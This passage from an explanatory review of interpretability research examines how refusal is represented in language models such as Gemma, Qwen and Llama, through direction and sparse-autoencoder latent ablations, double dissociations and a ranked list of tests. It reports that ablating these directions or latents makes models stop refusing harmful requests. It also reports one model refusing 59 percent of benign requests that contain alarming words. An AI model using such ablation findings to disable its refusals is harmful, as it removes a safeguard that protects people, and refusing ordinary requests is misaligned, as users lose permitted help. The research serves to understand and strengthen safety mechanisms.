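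Adding the separate effects counts any general disturbance to the model twice, so the comparison needs a correction. Subtracting the average random control leaves separate effects of 35 and 44 points in Gemma, which sum to 79, compared with 52 for all four directions together. In Qwen it leaves 15 and 20 points, which sum to 35, compared with 34 together. This correction is rough because the controls for a single condition differ by as much as 25 points. The Gemma results suggest that the main direction and the other three overlap in their effect on refusal, while the Qwen results are compatible with independence.

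Kim and colleagues conclude that refusal extends beyond the main direction, and their data support this. They do not claim to have found separate mechanisms. They tested addition only for the main direction and did not measure whether ablating some directions changed the expression of the others. Their models also contained deliberately trained backdoors, and later layers could restore what the single-layer ablation had removed.

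### Double dissociation between kinds of refusal

A double dissociation occurs when one intervention impairs behaviour A but not B, and another does the reverse. It is stronger evidence of separate mechanisms than a single dissociation, which might arise just because A is easier to disrupt.

In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova looked for separate mechanisms by comparing refusals of harmful requests with refusals of questions about the model itself, such as requests for its system prompt. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.25. For each direction, they ablated 250 associated sparse autoencoder latents at layer 20.

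| Latents ablated | Refusal of harmful requests | Refusal of self-reference questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful-content | 55% | 100% |
| Self-reference | 95% | 35% |

Ablating random latents did not change the rates. Both directions used ordinary questions as the baseline, but a classifier trained without those questions separated harmful requests from self-reference questions perfectly, so the shared baseline alone does not explain why the directions differ.

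The self-reference result is weaker than it looks because the refusal score also counts softer deflections. When a language model judged the answers, ablating the self-reference latents lowered formal refusals from 65 to 40 percent but raised deflections from 35 to 50 percent. Average compliance, on a scale from 0 to 5, rose by only 0.20 (interval −0.15 to 0.55), so the ablation mostly changed how the model declined. For harmful requests, ablating the harmful-content latents raised compliance by 0.85 (interval 0.30 to 1.50).

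The samples are also small, with 10 prompts per category for fitting the directions and 10 to 20 for testing. If the 55 percent figure comes from 20 prompts, it represents 11 refusals and has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 32 to 77 percent. That range is still well below the original rate, so the main effect is unlikely to be due to chance. But 20 refusals out of 20 are compatible with a true rate as low as 83 percent, so the test could have missed a moderate effect on the other kind of refusal.

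Khindkar and Povarova think two separate circuits are more likely than two detectors that feed one shared refusal mechanism. The shared mechanism would also produce the double dissociation, because disabling one detector would leave the other able to trigger refusal. Their evidence is that the two effects vary differently across layers. The harmful-content latents had almost no effect on compliance at layer 9 and a clear effect at layers 20 and 31, while the self-reference effect was already 0.35 at layer 9.

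Two detectors at different depths would also have different profiles, even if both fed the same refusal stage. The spillover at layer 31 fits a shared late stage, as does a steering result. Adding the harmful-content direction on 10 self-reference questions left most refusals in place but raised safety vocabulary from 2.6 to 10.4 matches per 100 tokens, compared with 1.1 to 2.2 for random directions. Part of the rise comes from formulaic phrases such as "I cannot provide", but it still suggests the harm signal can reach the stage that words a refusal even when something else triggered the refusal. Two detectors feeding one refusal stage therefore seem at least as likely as two circuits.

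*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports a double dissociation between producing harmful content and refusing. Pruning weights to impair either ability left the other intact. These two abilities have different outputs. Two mechanisms that both produce refusals are harder to separate because their signals have to meet somewhere before the output.

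### Harmfulness and refusal as stages

Two directions can also belong to successive stages of one mechanism. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with activations at the last token of the whole prompt, including the chat template. At the end of the instruction, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, regardless of whether the model refused it, while at the end of the prompt they clustered by whether the model refused.

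The researchers extracted a harmfulness direction from the end of the instruction and a refusal direction from the end of the prompt. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates alone could not distinguish the two. They therefore appended a question about whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

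This is good evidence that the directions have different effects, but the refusal half of the test has a flaw. Commenting on an online post about *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader pointed out that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by eliciting tokens with a refusing meaning. If so, it could push the model towards "No" and hide a change in its judgement of harm. Neutral answer labels, such as A and B, would remove this problem.

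*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) used a similar test in other models. Adding a harm direction reversed 33 percent of answers in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and 23 percent in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the effect is real but often fails to change the answer. Across four models, refusal depended on harm in two, though the evidence for one of these was only correlational. It depended on broader moral content in the third, and the tests could not determine what it depended on in the fourth. A result from one model family may not hold in another.

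Other research also describes a sequence from detecting harm to refusing. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) traces influence from features for harmful concepts to later features that directly affect refusal. *Differentiated Directional Intervention* (Zhang and Sun, 2026) likewise treats detecting harm and carrying out a refusal as distinct processes. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studies a multilingual model and places harm detection in the middle layers and the writing of refusals in later ones. In that model, the change in activations that accompanied refusal had a cosine of at most 0.10 with the harm direction at every layer.

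But the cosine between harm and refusal directions is not always low. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found cosines between 0.69 and 0.86 in five models when it compared a direction that separates harmful from benign requests with one that separates refused harmful requests from answered ones. The choice of token may explain part of the disagreement, because a direction taken where the model is about to answer can reflect whether it will refuse as well as what was requested.

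The choice of prompts can also make two directions look more separate than they are. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) withdrew an earlier claim that refusal depends on a feature separate from harm. The claim was based on a cosine of about 0.1, measured on prompts where many benign requests contained alarming words. A new set of prompts varied harmfulness and alarming words separately. The model refused 59 percent of benign requests with alarming words and 8 percent of those without, so mistaken refusals had distorted the refusal direction and lowered the cosine in the earlier measurement.

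If one direction represents detected harm and triggers a second that signals refusal, the two use different components and represent different things. But they are not two separate refusal mechanisms in the behavioural sense, because breaking either stage stops the refusal. A defender who monitored both would learn which stage had failed, but the model would have no backup way to refuse.

### Features that appear when others are gone

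Backup mechanisms cause the opposite problem, because ablating one mechanism at a time can make each look unimportant. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) searched for sparse autoencoder latents whose ablation makes Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B stop refusing. They started with latents close to the refusal direction and discarded those that had little effect on the probability of an answer starting with "I". This left 2,538 latents in Gemma and 110 in Llama, across 861 harmful prompts.

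Many of these latents (1,656 in Gemma and 77 in Llama) were inactive on the prompts where they seemed to matter. Leaving them out of the ablation reduced the number of prompts on which refusal failed from about 284 to 103 in Gemma and from about 600 to 372 in Llama, although it should have made no difference. Prakash and colleagues conclude that ablating active latents switches on dormant ones, which then help restore refusal. Ablating equal numbers of random active latents almost never stopped refusal.

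A single ablation would therefore understate how much refusal normally depends on the active latents. To measure their direct contribution, a researcher could hold the dormant latents at zero during the ablation. Comparing this with an ordinary ablation would show how much the dormant latents compensate.

The Llama result is hard to interpret as a backup that responds to harmful requests. After the ablation, 74 percent of the dormant latents became active on system tokens, and about 97 percent of those did so on the beginning-of-text token. Attention cannot bring information from the request back to that earlier token, so the activation there cannot depend on whether the request is harmful, and the ablation itself must have changed it. Attention can still carry this change to later tokens, but it may be a side effect of the intervention rather than a backup for a failed safety check.

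In Gemma, the dormant latents were active on a wider range of tokens. Artificially raising their activation also made the model describe meditation as harmful or refuse to discuss it, so they can influence refusal. In Llama, the same intervention only made the model repeat "no" and show similar signs.

Prakash and colleagues then used a model of pairwise interactions to find a second set of latents. In Llama, ablating only this set stopped refusal on 330 of 372 prompts. The same ablation also switched off 12 percent of the active latents in the original set and reduced the activation of the rest by 81 percent, so the second set may work largely through the first rather than as a separate mechanism. In Gemma, ablating the second set stopped refusal on only 8 prompts, while ablating the original set switched the second one off completely.

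These results cover two models, and the latents may change from one autoencoder training run to the next. Prakash and colleagues cite a finding that only about 30 percent of latents match between autoencoders of the same kind trained from different random starting points. Repeating the search with several autoencoders would show whether the backups exist in the language model or result from how one autoencoder decomposes its activations.

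### Tests in order of strength

The following tests run from the weakest evidence for separate mechanisms to the strongest.

1. Compare the cosine between the directions with their split-half cosines. A much lower value rules out two noisy estimates of the same direction.

2. Ablate and add each direction alone, with random interventions of equal size as controls. Clear effects rule out directions that only predict refusal, and they rule out general disturbance as the whole explanation.

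3. Ablate each direction and measure the other, using prompts, tokens and layers that played no part in finding them and holding normalisation fixed. If nothing changes, a chain through those layers is unlikely, but a shared final stage remains possible.

4. Look for a double dissociation between kinds of request, with enough prompts to detect moderate effects on the other kind. This rules out a single detector for both kinds. It does not rule out two detectors that feed one refuser.

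5. Ablate neither direction, either one and both, and report results for each prompt in probabilities and log-odds. If the second ablation still lowers refusal after the first, neither direction works only through the other, provided the order does not matter and the first ablation was complete. This test also exposes backups that single ablations miss.

6. Add each direction to harmless prompts while ablating the other at every layer. If the model refuses in both cases, neither direction needs the other to cause refusal, which rules out a chain in either order.

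7. Identify the components that write and read each direction, then disable each group separately. If this removes the effects of only the matching direction, the two do not share the computation up to the point where their signals meet. Repeating the previous two tests with these components, instead of the directions, would give the strongest evidence that each group can produce refusal without the other.
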